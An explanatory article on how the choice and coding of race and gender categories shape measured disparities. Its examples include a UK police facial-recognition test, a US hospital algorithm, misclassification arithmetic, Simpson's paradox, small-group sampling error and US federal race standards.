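# How the choice of race and gender categories hides or reveals disparities

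## What does it mean to say that measurement is modelling?

Governments, researchers and companies often describe inequality by comparing groups. They might compare unemployment among ethnic minorities with unemployment in the majority, or a product's failures for women with its failures for men. A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome, or in how well a system works for them. It does not by itself prove discrimination, because groups can differ for many reasons. A disparity always depends on categories, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare, write the question that sorts people into them, and choose what to do with people who fit none of the answers.

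The choice of race and gender categories has long mattered in official statistics and social science. It now also matters in algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated systems treat people equitably. Social scientists call the work of making such choices measurement modelling. The term reflects the view that recording a person's race or gender requires assumptions about what race or gender is and how an answer on a form relates to it, and that researchers can test many of these assumptions.

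### The decisions behind one disparity

British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the stored faces that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office with 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). With the threshold at 0.8, searches for people who were not in the collection still returned a match 0.04% of the time for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black.

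These figures reflect a choice to measure false matches. At a threshold of 0.9 the software made no false matches, so this disparity disappears. But it missed more of the people who were in the collection, failing to return the right person in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for White volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. Asian volunteers therefore fared worse than White volunteers on false matches at 0.8 but better on misses at 0.9. At 0.7 the false-match rates were 51.0% for Black and 11.6% for White volunteers. That gap is about 39 percentage points, compared with 5 at 0.8, but the ratio is only about four to one, compared with more than a hundred to one. The ratio at 0.8 is fragile, though, because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself. Police forces have a stake in such choices. Wilding and Boffey reported that forces successfully lobbied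 to use a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The laboratory merged the Metropolitan Police's codes for self-defined ethnicity into three groups. "Asian" covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and any other Asian background; the definition lists four codes, but the table of volunteers adds a fifth. The laboratory chose these three groups because they are the largest in the national population and in arrest records, which is a reasonable ground for a police test. However, the 24 volunteers under "Mixed and Other" therefore have no rate of their own. For gender, the test used female and male, although a footnote in the same document defines gender as male, female "or another category". The false-match rate for Black volunteers is 5.5% overall, but splitting it by gender gives 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

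Volunteers placed themselves in these groups, but it is less obvious whose group should count. The published rates sort searches by the ethnicity of the person in the submitted photograph, whereas a false match harms the person in the database, who becomes a possible suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top false candidate. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of submitted photographs from six ethnicity and gender groups, Black women made up 37% of those candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the photographs to match arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%.

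The Home Office responded that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias (Eastern Eye, *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). A finding of no significant bias depends on the same decisions about outcomes and groups as a finding of bias, and also on how many people are in each group.

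### From an idea to a recorded value

The vocabulary for these decisions comes largely from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), which brought it into computer science from political science, education and psychology. A construct is an idea, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into recorded data. A measurement model is the set of assumptions, stated or unstated, that links the construct to the data. In the paper's example, the simplest model of socioeconomic status treats it as equal to income and treats recorded income as free of error. That model would assign a low socioeconomic status to an artist with great wealth but little income.

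A race question has the same parts. Race is the construct, and a closed-ended question, which has a fixed list of answers, is the operationalisation. The measurement model is usually unstated. In its simplest form, it is the assumption that the box a person ticks always matches their race.

Jacobs and Wallach introduce error through height, which seems to need no model at all. Yet someone must decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. Even after that, a ruler held at a slight angle gives a slightly wrong reading. They write each reading as

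recorded height = true height + error

and note that analysts commonly assume errors that average zero, follow a normal distribution and have a small variance. If the assumption holds, the average of many readings converges on the true height. It fails for heights that people report on dating websites. Toma and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that both men and women overstate their height there, but that men do so more often and by more. The consequence for a comparison follows from the equation:

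recorded gap = true gap + (men's average error − women's average error)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that men add 2 cm on average and women add 0.5 cm. The recorded gap is then 1.5 cm too wide, and sampling a million people instead of a thousand would only make the wrong answer look more precise. With categories, the error is misclassification, which means recording a person in a category other than the one the measurement is meant to capture. This error can also differ between groups.

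### Reliability and validity

Random and systematic errors need different checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. Construct reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated and the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach's example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit whose software totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Two monthly salaries paid on 30 March and 29 April could count as one month's income, so the same earnings gave different results depending on the date of the claim. The corresponding check for a race or gender question is to ask the same people again. A changed answer is harder to interpret than a changed total, because a person's gender identity may have changed since the first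 answer.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to capture and is fit for its use. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies each to a race or gender question.

| Aspect of validity | What to ask about a race or gender question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible, or do they show no Koreans in a district with a well-known Korean community? |
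| Content | Do the answers cover what the survey means by race, whether that is ancestry, identity or treatment by others, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the answers agree with a well-tested record of the same thing, such as an interview in which the same people described themselves? |
| Discriminant | Does a race question pick up nationality or religion more strongly than the real connection between them would explain? |
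| Predictive | Do the recorded categories help to predict something outside the question that should be related to race, such as experience of police stops? |
| Hypothesis | Do the data support well-established findings, such as a gender pay gap where other good evidence shows one? |
| Consequential | What does using the question do to people, for instance when a website refuses an account to anyone who selects neither "Male" nor "Female"? |

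Content validity is especially important for measures of race and gender. It has three parts: whether people agree on what the construct means, whether the measurement draws on all the right observable things and only those, and whether it combines them in the right way. Convergent validity is the easiest kind to misuse. Two surveys that use the same five categories will tend to agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the five categories are adequate.

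Consequential validity differs from the other types of validity because a question can have bad effects and still accurately record what it was meant to record. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, concedes that it is not obviously a part of validity. The educational researcher Samuel Messick argued for including it because a measure changes the world it describes. Once schools use test scores to judge teachers, for example, teachers teach to the test. Similarly, a gender field with two values affects who can open an account, and therefore who appears in the data afterwards. Checking for such effects seems more important than deciding whether to call them a matter of validity or ethics.

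Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people must argue for with several kinds of evidence, so none of their seven types of validity is a pass-or-fail test. Computer scientists have tended to rely on a narrower check, whether a model predicts the recorded outcome well on new data. A model can pass that check even if the recorded outcome was the wrong one to predict.

### Health-care cost in place of health need

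The best-known example of that failure comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to select patients for extra-care programmes, which are for people with the greatest health needs. The algorithm uses a patient's predicted cost in the coming year as a proxy for need, and does not take race as an input.

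The risk score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score did not measure need equally well. At the score that triggers automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which made them look healthier. The researchers attribute the lower spending to barriers to care and to worse treatment or lower trust within it.

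Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. This second comparison is more useful to a developer because it changes only the operationalisation and requires no adjustment by race.

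The study also had to measure race, which it did using hospital records of what patients had reported. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, including people who also gave another race. They then excluded patients who gave any other non-White identity and counted everyone remaining as White. They acknowledge that this rules out any study of overlapping racial and ethnic identities. A different rule for patients with more than one identity would have produced somewhat different groups, but it seems unlikely to have removed a gap this large.

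### Why a fairness result needs an earlier measurement

Group fairness is the requirement that a system treat different groups similarly in some stated respect. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a widely available software package, lists several versions. Demographic parity requires that a system select people at the same rate in every group. Others compare errors, and for these two rates are basic:

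false positive rate for group *a* = P(flagged | condition absent, recorded group = *a*)

false negative rate for group *a* = P(not flagged | condition present, recorded group = *a*)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the police test, the false positive rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the collection returns a match, and the false negative rate is how often a search for someone who is in the collection fails to return that person. Equalised odds, which Jacobs and Wallach call error-rate balance, requires both rates to be the same in every group.

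People disagree about which of these versions to use. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups, a property called predictive parity. An invented example shows how these claims can both be true. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 100 do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 100 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 20%. In the second it flags 200 people, of whom 40 do not reoffend, so the rate is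 40 out of 800, or 5%. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes look mathematical but are really about values, because each side has operationalised a different understanding of fairness.

They then turn briefly to demographic factors. Both error rates above depend on the recorded group, as does every other version of group fairness in some form. Race and gender are themselves essentially contested constructs, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways, which vary across cultures and over time. So anyone measuring group fairness must often measure race or gender first, with all the assumptions that involves. A system can satisfy equalised odds for the groups recorded in a dataset but violate it for the groups people had in mind.

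Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race and gender, and warn that inferring either from other data is likely to cause harm even when done carefully. They offer no data in this passage, and need none, because they show only that a fairness result depends on an earlier measurement. How much another reasonable set of categories would change the result is an empirical question whose answer will vary from case to case.

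### Is it trivial to say that everything is a model?

One objection to the slogan "measurement is modelling" is that it applies to every measurement, and this objection seems correct. If even height requires a model, then saying that race requires one does not distinguish race from height or give any reason to doubt a particular disparity. A hospital manager who hears that the figures on ethnicity "rest on assumptions" has learned nothing to act on.

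It is a weaker objection to the practice, because the assumptions are specific and many can be tested. An analyst who compares false positive rates by recorded ethnicity assumes, among other things, that people would give the same answer next month, that the list has an answer for nearly everyone, and that recording errors are no more common among people whom the system flags. A repeat survey tests the first assumption, and a count of blank and write-in answers gives some evidence on the second. To test the third, the analyst can collect a better measurement for a random subset and compare it with the original record. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a review of AI-generated measurements for economists, examines how validation samples of this kind can support sound conclusions even when the AI-generated measurements have arbitrary biases. The dating-website study and the hospital study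 both found errors this way and showed their direction and size.

Measurement modelling also separates two kinds of dispute that are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the broad, disputed idea behind a word, the explicit definition that a particular project adopts, the instrument that collects the data, and the data themselves. People can disagree about whether the definition is the right one, or they can accept it and disagree about whether the instrument captures it.

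Suppose a clerk records a patient as White and the patient says she is Black. If the hospital set out to record self-identified race, the race a person reports for themselves, the clerk made an error that asking patients would correct. If the hospital wants to know whether staff treat patients differently according to how they look, it needs ascribed race, the race that others assign, and the clerk's entry may be the better record. Collecting more data will not settle which of these the hospital ought to study. Jacobs describes such choices as governance, since they determine who belongs in which category, and argues that they usually go unnoticed inside technical work.

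Wallach and colleagues point out that when two instruments disagree and rest on different definitions, it can be difficult to tell whether the definitions or the instruments are responsible. They also accept that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, except that higher stakes call for more evidence. Measurements of race and gender are harder to validate than measurements of height. The equation for height includes a true value, which a careful person with a ruler can get close to. A validation sample for race also needs a reference standard. This is usually the person's own answer, which is the right standard only if the study set out to measure self-identification.

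## How can the choice of groups shrink, create or reverse a disparity?

Simple arithmetic shows how much a disparity can depend on the categories, even when nothing else about the measurement changes.

### Averaging over a broad group

A broad group's rate is the weighted average of the rates of the detailed groups inside it. The weights are the detailed groups' shares of the broad group:

broad rate = (share 1 × rate 1) + (share 2 × rate 2) + ...

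In an invented example, group A has two parts, one with three quarters of the group's cases of a disease and the other with one quarter. A screening test misses 10% of cases in the first part and 30% in the second, so its miss rate for group A is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. If the test also misses 15% of cases in group B, a comparison of A with B finds no disparity, even though a quarter of the patients in group A face twice the miss rate of group B.

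Averaging can also make a disparity seem to affect people who do not have it. If a third group, C, has a miss rate of 10%, A looks 5 percentage points worse, although most of A has the same rate as C. A health service that responded with extra tests for everyone in A would spend most of the money on patients with no disadvantage.

The same reasoning extends to any number of groups through the variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of the detailed groups' rates splits exactly into two parts:

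total variance = variance between broad groups + average variance within broad groups

The between-group part is the weighted average of each broad group's squared distance from the overall mean. If A and B have equal numbers of cases, the overall miss rate is 15% and the total variance is 0.375 × 5² + 0.125 × 15² + 0.5 × 0² = 37.5 squared percentage points. The between-group part is zero because A and B have the same average, so all the variation lies inside A. Splitting a group moves variance from the within-group part to the between-group part, and merging groups moves it back.

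### Recording people in the wrong group

Misclassification also averages different people together, but in a mixture that nobody chose. Take one group and everyone outside it. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people recorded in the group who truly belong there, and NPV (negative predictive value) the share of people recorded outside it who truly belong outside. Assume for now that the errors do not depend on the outcome, so that within each true group the people with wrong records have the same average outcome as the people with correct ones. Then:

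recorded rate inside = PPV × true rate inside + (1 − PPV) × true rate outside

recorded rate outside = NPV × true rate outside + (1 − NPV) × true rate inside

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) credits this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. The multiplier is 1 when the records are perfect and 0 when they have no relation to the truth. At values in between, the gap shrinks but keeps its direction.

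Misclassification shrinks measured gaps most for rare groups. In another invented example, 500 people in a population of 100,000 (0.5%) belong to a group. Clerks record all 500 correctly but wrongly add 0.3% of the other 99,500 people, or about 299. PPV is then 500 ÷ 799, or about 63%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.3 points, even though 99.7% of the records are correct. For a group with 20% of the population, the same error rate adds 240 people to 20,000, and PPV is almost 99%. The rare group is affected more because it has few true members, while the errors come from a very large number of other people.

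Farahat found this pattern in LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. In the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly labelled only 10 of 3,502 non-remote jobs as remote, again about 0.3%. But it labelled only 26 jobs as remote in all, so those 10 errors made up 38% of the jobs it labelled remote. These figures treat the employer's own entry as correct. When Farahat audited the postings across the whole dataset, 86% of the jobs that the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote were remote according to their text, so errors in the employers' entries had made the model's labels look less precise than they were.

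A larger sample does not remove the error, just as it does not correct the overstated heights on dating websites. The usual 95% confidence interval is a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but in Farahat's data it did not contain the true value in any of 200 repeated samples.

According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, errors unrelated to the outcome usually shrink a difference, but not always. One exception arises when there are more than two groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that each recorded group's average is then a weighted mixture of the averages of all the true groups with members in it. Suppose that groups D and E both have a rate of 20% and group F has a rate of 40%. If one in ten people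 recorded as E really belongs to F, E's recorded rate is 22%, and a gap appears between D and E where none exists. Xin and colleagues also prove that if errors between each pair of groups balance, with as many people moving one way as the other, the overall variance between groups cannot rise, although an individual gap can still grow.

### When errors depend on the outcome

The formula for two groups fails if people with wrong records have different outcomes from the rest of their group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an imaginary lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70 of the 100 people in the advantaged group and 30 of the 100 in the disadvantaged group, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. An analyst with no record of group membership uses neighbourhood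 as a proxy, counting everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. The recorded approval rates are then 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 100. PPV and NPV are both 70% here, so errors unrelated to approval would have shrunk the gap to (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) × 40 = 16 points.

Farahat's general formula covers such cases by adding two terms to the earlier one. These terms depend on how much outcomes differ between people with wrong records and correctly recorded members of the same true group. In the LinkedIn data, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it identified. The model tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low, and about two thirds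 of that bias came from which jobs the model missed. The usual test, which checks only the jobs labelled remote, would have found very few errors.

Xin and colleagues show that the same guessed race labels can shrink or enlarge a gap. They linked North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race, to average car-insurance premiums for each voter's postal area, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters' average monthly premium was $2.66 higher than White voters'. When race was guessed from names and addresses, the gap rose to $3.42. Both the errors in these guesses and the premiums depended on where people lived. The researchers also replaced each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group, so that errors could no longer depend on individual premiums. The same guessed labels then gave a gap of $1.71.

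A disparity in death rates can even reverse, because the rates often combine two records of race. The number of deaths usually comes from death certificates, on which a doctor or funeral director enters the person's race, while the population size comes from what people told the census (*The Contributions of Selected Diseases to Disparities in Death Rates*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 10,000 people in a small group die in a year, and 8,000 of the 1,000,000 in a large group. The true death rates are 1.0% and 0.8%. If death certificates record 30 of the small group's deaths under the large group, the rates become 70 ÷ 10,000 = 0.70% and 8,030 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.80%, so the small group appears to have the lower death rate.

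This seems to have happened in the United States. *Colorectal Cancer Incidence and Mortality Disparities in New Mexico* reports that national data appear to show lower mortality among American Indians than among White people, but that correcting for misclassification reverses the difference. How often deaths are misclassified varies by place. In New Mexico, fewer than 4% of American Indian and Alaska Native deaths had the wrong race recorded. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) used the race that members of a national sample had reported for themselves instead of the race on their death certificates.

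The errors can also depend on how someone died. Noymer, Penner and Saperstein (2011), in *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, compared certificates with later interviews of the next of kin. Among people whose relatives reported the same race, certificates were more likely to list American Indian if the cause of death was cirrhosis, and Black if it was homicide. This raises the recorded number of American Indian deaths from cirrhosis, whereas the general undercount lowers it. A single correction for all causes of death would therefore be wrong for some of them.

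### Reversal without any errors

A gap can reverse even when every record is correct. In this invented example, each member of groups X and Y takes one of two exams.

| | X passes | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easier exam | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Harder exam | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both exams together | 390 of 1,100 (35.5%) | 820 of 1,100 (74.5%) |

X is 10 points ahead on each exam but 39 points behind overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Each group's overall pass rate is an average of its rates on the two exams, weighted by the share of its members who took each one. Ten elevenths of X took the harder exam, while ten elevenths of Y took the easier one. If Y's members had taken the exams in the same proportions as X's and kept their own pass rate on each, 25.5% of them would have passed, 10 points below X's rate. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling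 Updating* (2017) notes that a reversal is mathematically impossible when both groups have the same weights.

Unequal weights can also create an overall gap between groups that do equally well on each exam. If X's pass rates fell to Y's 80% and 20%, X would still be 49 points behind overall. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists this as a variant of Simpson's paradox called Yule's association paradox.

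In the best-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study in autumn 1973. Yet women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments that *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) shows separately. The overall gap arose because men and women tended to apply to different departments.

An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the more detailed comparison is the correct one. Suppose that the students in the table chose their exams freely, and the question is whether examiners marked X's papers more harshly. Then it makes sense to compare students who took the same exam. Now suppose that teachers pushed members of X into the harder exam because of their group. The choice of exam is then part of the unfair treatment, and comparing students within each exam hides most of the harm. The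 table is the same in both cases, so the analyst must also know how students came to take each exam and what the comparison is meant to find out. Similarly, an analyst can use Berkeley's departmental figures to examine whether departments favoured men among their applicants, but can learn little from them about why women applied to different departments, or why the university had so few places in some of them.

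Researchers increasingly treat this as a problem of causal explanation. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes two causes of conflicting trends. One is a third factor that affects both group membership and the outcome, or is at least unevenly spread across the groups, as the exams are here. The other is a relationship that really differs between subgroups, so no single comparison describes everyone. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) likewise argues that one explanation rarely accounts for a disparity in every part of a population.

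The direction of a disparity in police searches can depend on the level of risk. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) compared how often officers frisked people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but frisked Black people more often among those at high risk. If most Hispanic people in the data were low-risk and most Black people high-risk, officers would have frisked most members of each group at a higher rate than equally risky members of the other group. Any single figure for the gap depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each level of risk.

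A gap between women and men can reverse when an analyst separates ethnic groups, and it can change again when the analyst merges two of those groups. Misclassifying people can also hide a reversal. In another of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, a lender approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the other group in a rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in a poor one. More of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood, so its overall approval rate is lower, at 45% compared with 55%. An analyst who uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group would report a gap of 46 points instead of 10, and could not find that the disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate within each neighbourhood.

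### How splitting increases sampling error

The more finely an analyst divides a sample, the fewer people there are in each group, and the more its rate depends on who happened to be in the sample. The standard error describes the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is 15%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.1 percentage points for a group of 1,000 people, 3.6 for 100 and 7.1 for 25. Cutting a group to a quarter of its size doubles the standard error. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that accuracy for a group of one person can only be 0% or 100%.

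The British police test, for example, recorded 24 volunteers as "Mixed and Other". With one search each and a true miss rate of 10%, their observed rate would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the 4.4-point difference between Black and White volunteers' miss rates at the higher threshold. Publishing a separate rate would have made the group visible, but it would have been a poor guide to how well the software worked for them.

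Some groups are too small to show a detectable disparity even when every member is rejected. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be before a test could detect discrimination against it. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. If 35 people each had the ordinary 90% chance of rejection, all of them would be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35). In a smaller group, the rejection of every member is too likely to happen by chance to count as strong evidence.

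Many audits ignore group size and flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues tested this rule on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, by randomly dividing the records 20 times into one part for training a model and another for testing it. The rule flagged unfairness for one small group in about half of the divisions, so the result depended on how the records happened to be divided. In a set of census data, the same rule missed a gap in a large group that was below the limit, even though there was enough evidence to rule out chance.

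### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Chance can create a larger false disparity when an analyst looks through many groups and reports the worst result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test truly misses 15% of cases in every group. If an analyst divides 2,000 cases into two groups of 1,000, the observed miss rates will differ by about 1.3 points on average. With 20 groups of 100, the highest and lowest rates will differ by about 13 points on average. The gap grows because each rate is less precise and because the analyst now picks the extremes from 20 rates instead of two. If the analyst instead ran a separate significance test on each of the 20 groups at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%, assuming the tests were independent.

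Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every common summary of group differences that they examined. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. With equal group sizes, the more groups there were, the more these summaries exaggerated the true differences. A model could therefore seem more unequal by language than by age only because the data contained more languages than age bands. For the variance, the size of the bias is known exactly:

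expected observed variance between groups = true variance + average squared standard error

An analyst can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the last term. In the example with 20 groups, the true variance is zero and the last term is about 12.8 squared percentage points, so all the apparent variation is noise.

Lum and colleagues found that analysts need a second correction if they also want to show how uncertain the result is. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, which adds more chance variation. In 1,000 simulations with 100 groups and no true disparity, the 95% intervals never included the correct answer of zero, even after the first correction. After a second correction for the added variation, more than 99% of the intervals included zero.

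The researchers then examined a model that uses 1994 census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without the corrections, how often the model identified high earners seemed to differ clearly by race and age. With them, the differences were no longer distinguishable from zero. Large differences could still have gone undetected, because the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, and American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%.

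Searching the data for badly served groups, instead of starting with a fixed list, makes it more likely that chance will exaggerate a disparity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used such a search on a system that looks for enlarged hearts in medical images. In the 15 groups it found, the share of true cases that the system detected ranged from 10% to 98%, a wider range than among conventional groups. But the difference was statistically significant in only 7 of the 15. Some of these gaps are probably real, and a range this wide is worth investigating. Still, the group with the worst result in one sample will usually do somewhat better in the next, because its low result was partly due to chance. Testing the selected groups on new data gives a fairer estimate of the gaps.

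### What to do with groups that are too small

One response is to give small groups less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a well-known method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing the result with a limit. If the limit is 0.01, the weighted gap for a group with less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else. The method gives small groups less weight because their rates are uncertain, but this lowers the standard of fairness for people who may already be at a disadvantage. It also discourages data collection, because adding people from a badly served group increases that group's weight and can make a model that previously passed the test fail it.

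Another response is to count only the part of a gap that chance cannot easily explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores a gap by the distance between zero and the nearest end of its confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. The aim is to stop developers from making a model less accurate to remove a gap that exists only in the training data. However, a score of zero can mean either that a large sample shows little disparity or that the sample is too small to tell. Readers who treat zero as proof of fairness are therefore most likely to overlook disparities in the groups with the least data.

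Himmelreich and colleagues make this choice explicit by asking which side must prove its case. Suppose a system must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right for 19 of 25 people in one group, or 76%. Using their formula, the plausible range runs from about 62% to 90%. Because this range includes 70%, the system passes an optimistic test, which assumes it meets the standard until the data show otherwise, but fails a pessimistic test, which assumes it does not. With 1,000 people and the same 76%, it would pass both. The pessimistic test seems more appropriate when errors are serious, because it gives the developer a reason to collect more data about small groups.

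*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained fairness algorithms on data that treated Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups or more than ten, and always measured the results across the most detailed groups. Training with the most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gap between those groups, so the best categories for finding a disparity may differ from the best ones for reducing it.

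Merging small groups reduces sampling error but brings back the averaging problem. In the first invented example, a quarter of group A had a miss rate of 30%, while the average for the whole group was 15%. For those patients, the broad figure is wrong by 15 points however large the sample is. A separate estimate from only 25 of their cases would have a standard error of about 9 points, so it would usually be closer to the truth. If their true rate were 17% and the broad average still 15%, the broad figure would be wrong by only 2 points and would usually be closer than the separate estimate. An analyst cannot know beforehand how different a detailed group will be. Because broad records cannot be split later, the analyst needs detailed records to compare both estimates before deciding whether to merge the groups.

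## What do fixed race and ethnicity options leave out?

Detailed data exist only if a form lets people provide them. Most forms ask about race with a fixed list of answers, so the people who write the list also decide which comparisons analysts can make later.

### How a list of answers shapes the data

If a form offers "Asian" and nothing narrower, a Hmong patient and a Japanese patient have the same race entry. People who find no suitable answer must choose one they reject, leave the question blank or, if the form allows it, tick "other". The 2020 US census asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal statistics, reports in *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) that 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or appeared only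 under "Some Other Race".

A large "other" group is a sign that the list of options fits badly. Most federal forms can't reveal a bad fit this way, because the 1997 version of the federal rules forbids an "other" option unless a law requires it. Since 2005, a law has required it for the census and the American Community Survey, a large annual survey. The Office of Management and Budget also forbids a "prefer not to respond" option, although answering is nearly always voluntary. A blank could therefore come from someone who objects to the question or someone who found no option that fit.

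When people may tick several answers, somebody must also decide how to count them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people tick "American Indian or Alaska Native". Of these, 400 tick nothing else, and 20% of them have a certain disease. The other 600 also tick "White", and 10% of them have it. The federal standard encourages agencies to use one or more of these rules:

| Rule for counting | Rate for American Indian or Alaska Native | Where the 600 people go |
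|---|---|---|
| Alone or in combination | 14% of 1,000 people | Into both the American Indian and the White group |
| Common combinations shown separately | 20% of 400 people | Into a group of their own, with a rate of 10% |
| One multiracial group | 20% of 400 people | Into a group with everyone else who gave more than one answer |

If 10% of people who ticked only "White" have the disease, the gap between them and American Indian people is 4 points under the first rule and 10 points under the other two. The Office of Management and Budget points out that counting people alone or in combination helps find everyone who might face a particular risk. However, the groups then overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100%. A single multiracial group may include more than half of the people who identify as American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, so the office tells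 agencies to use this grouping only alongside another rule.

Most civil-rights reports have counted anyone who ticks "Hispanic" only as Hispanic, whatever race they give. They therefore leave Black Hispanic workers out of the figures for Black workers, even though the form recorded both answers.

### The federal standard since 1977

The American categories come from Statistical Policy Directive 15, which the office issued in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil-rights laws to enforce. The directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Ethnicity was separate and had only two options, Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) quotes the directive's rule for people of mixed background, who went into the category that "most closely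 reflects the individual's recognition in his community". This rule reduced a mixed background to one answer, based on how the community saw the person.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) made self-identification the preferred method, but still let an observer decide where that was more practical. It also allowed people to choose more than one race and split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories. Until then, a table that used only the minimum categories could not show whether Samoans fared differently from Chinese Americans.

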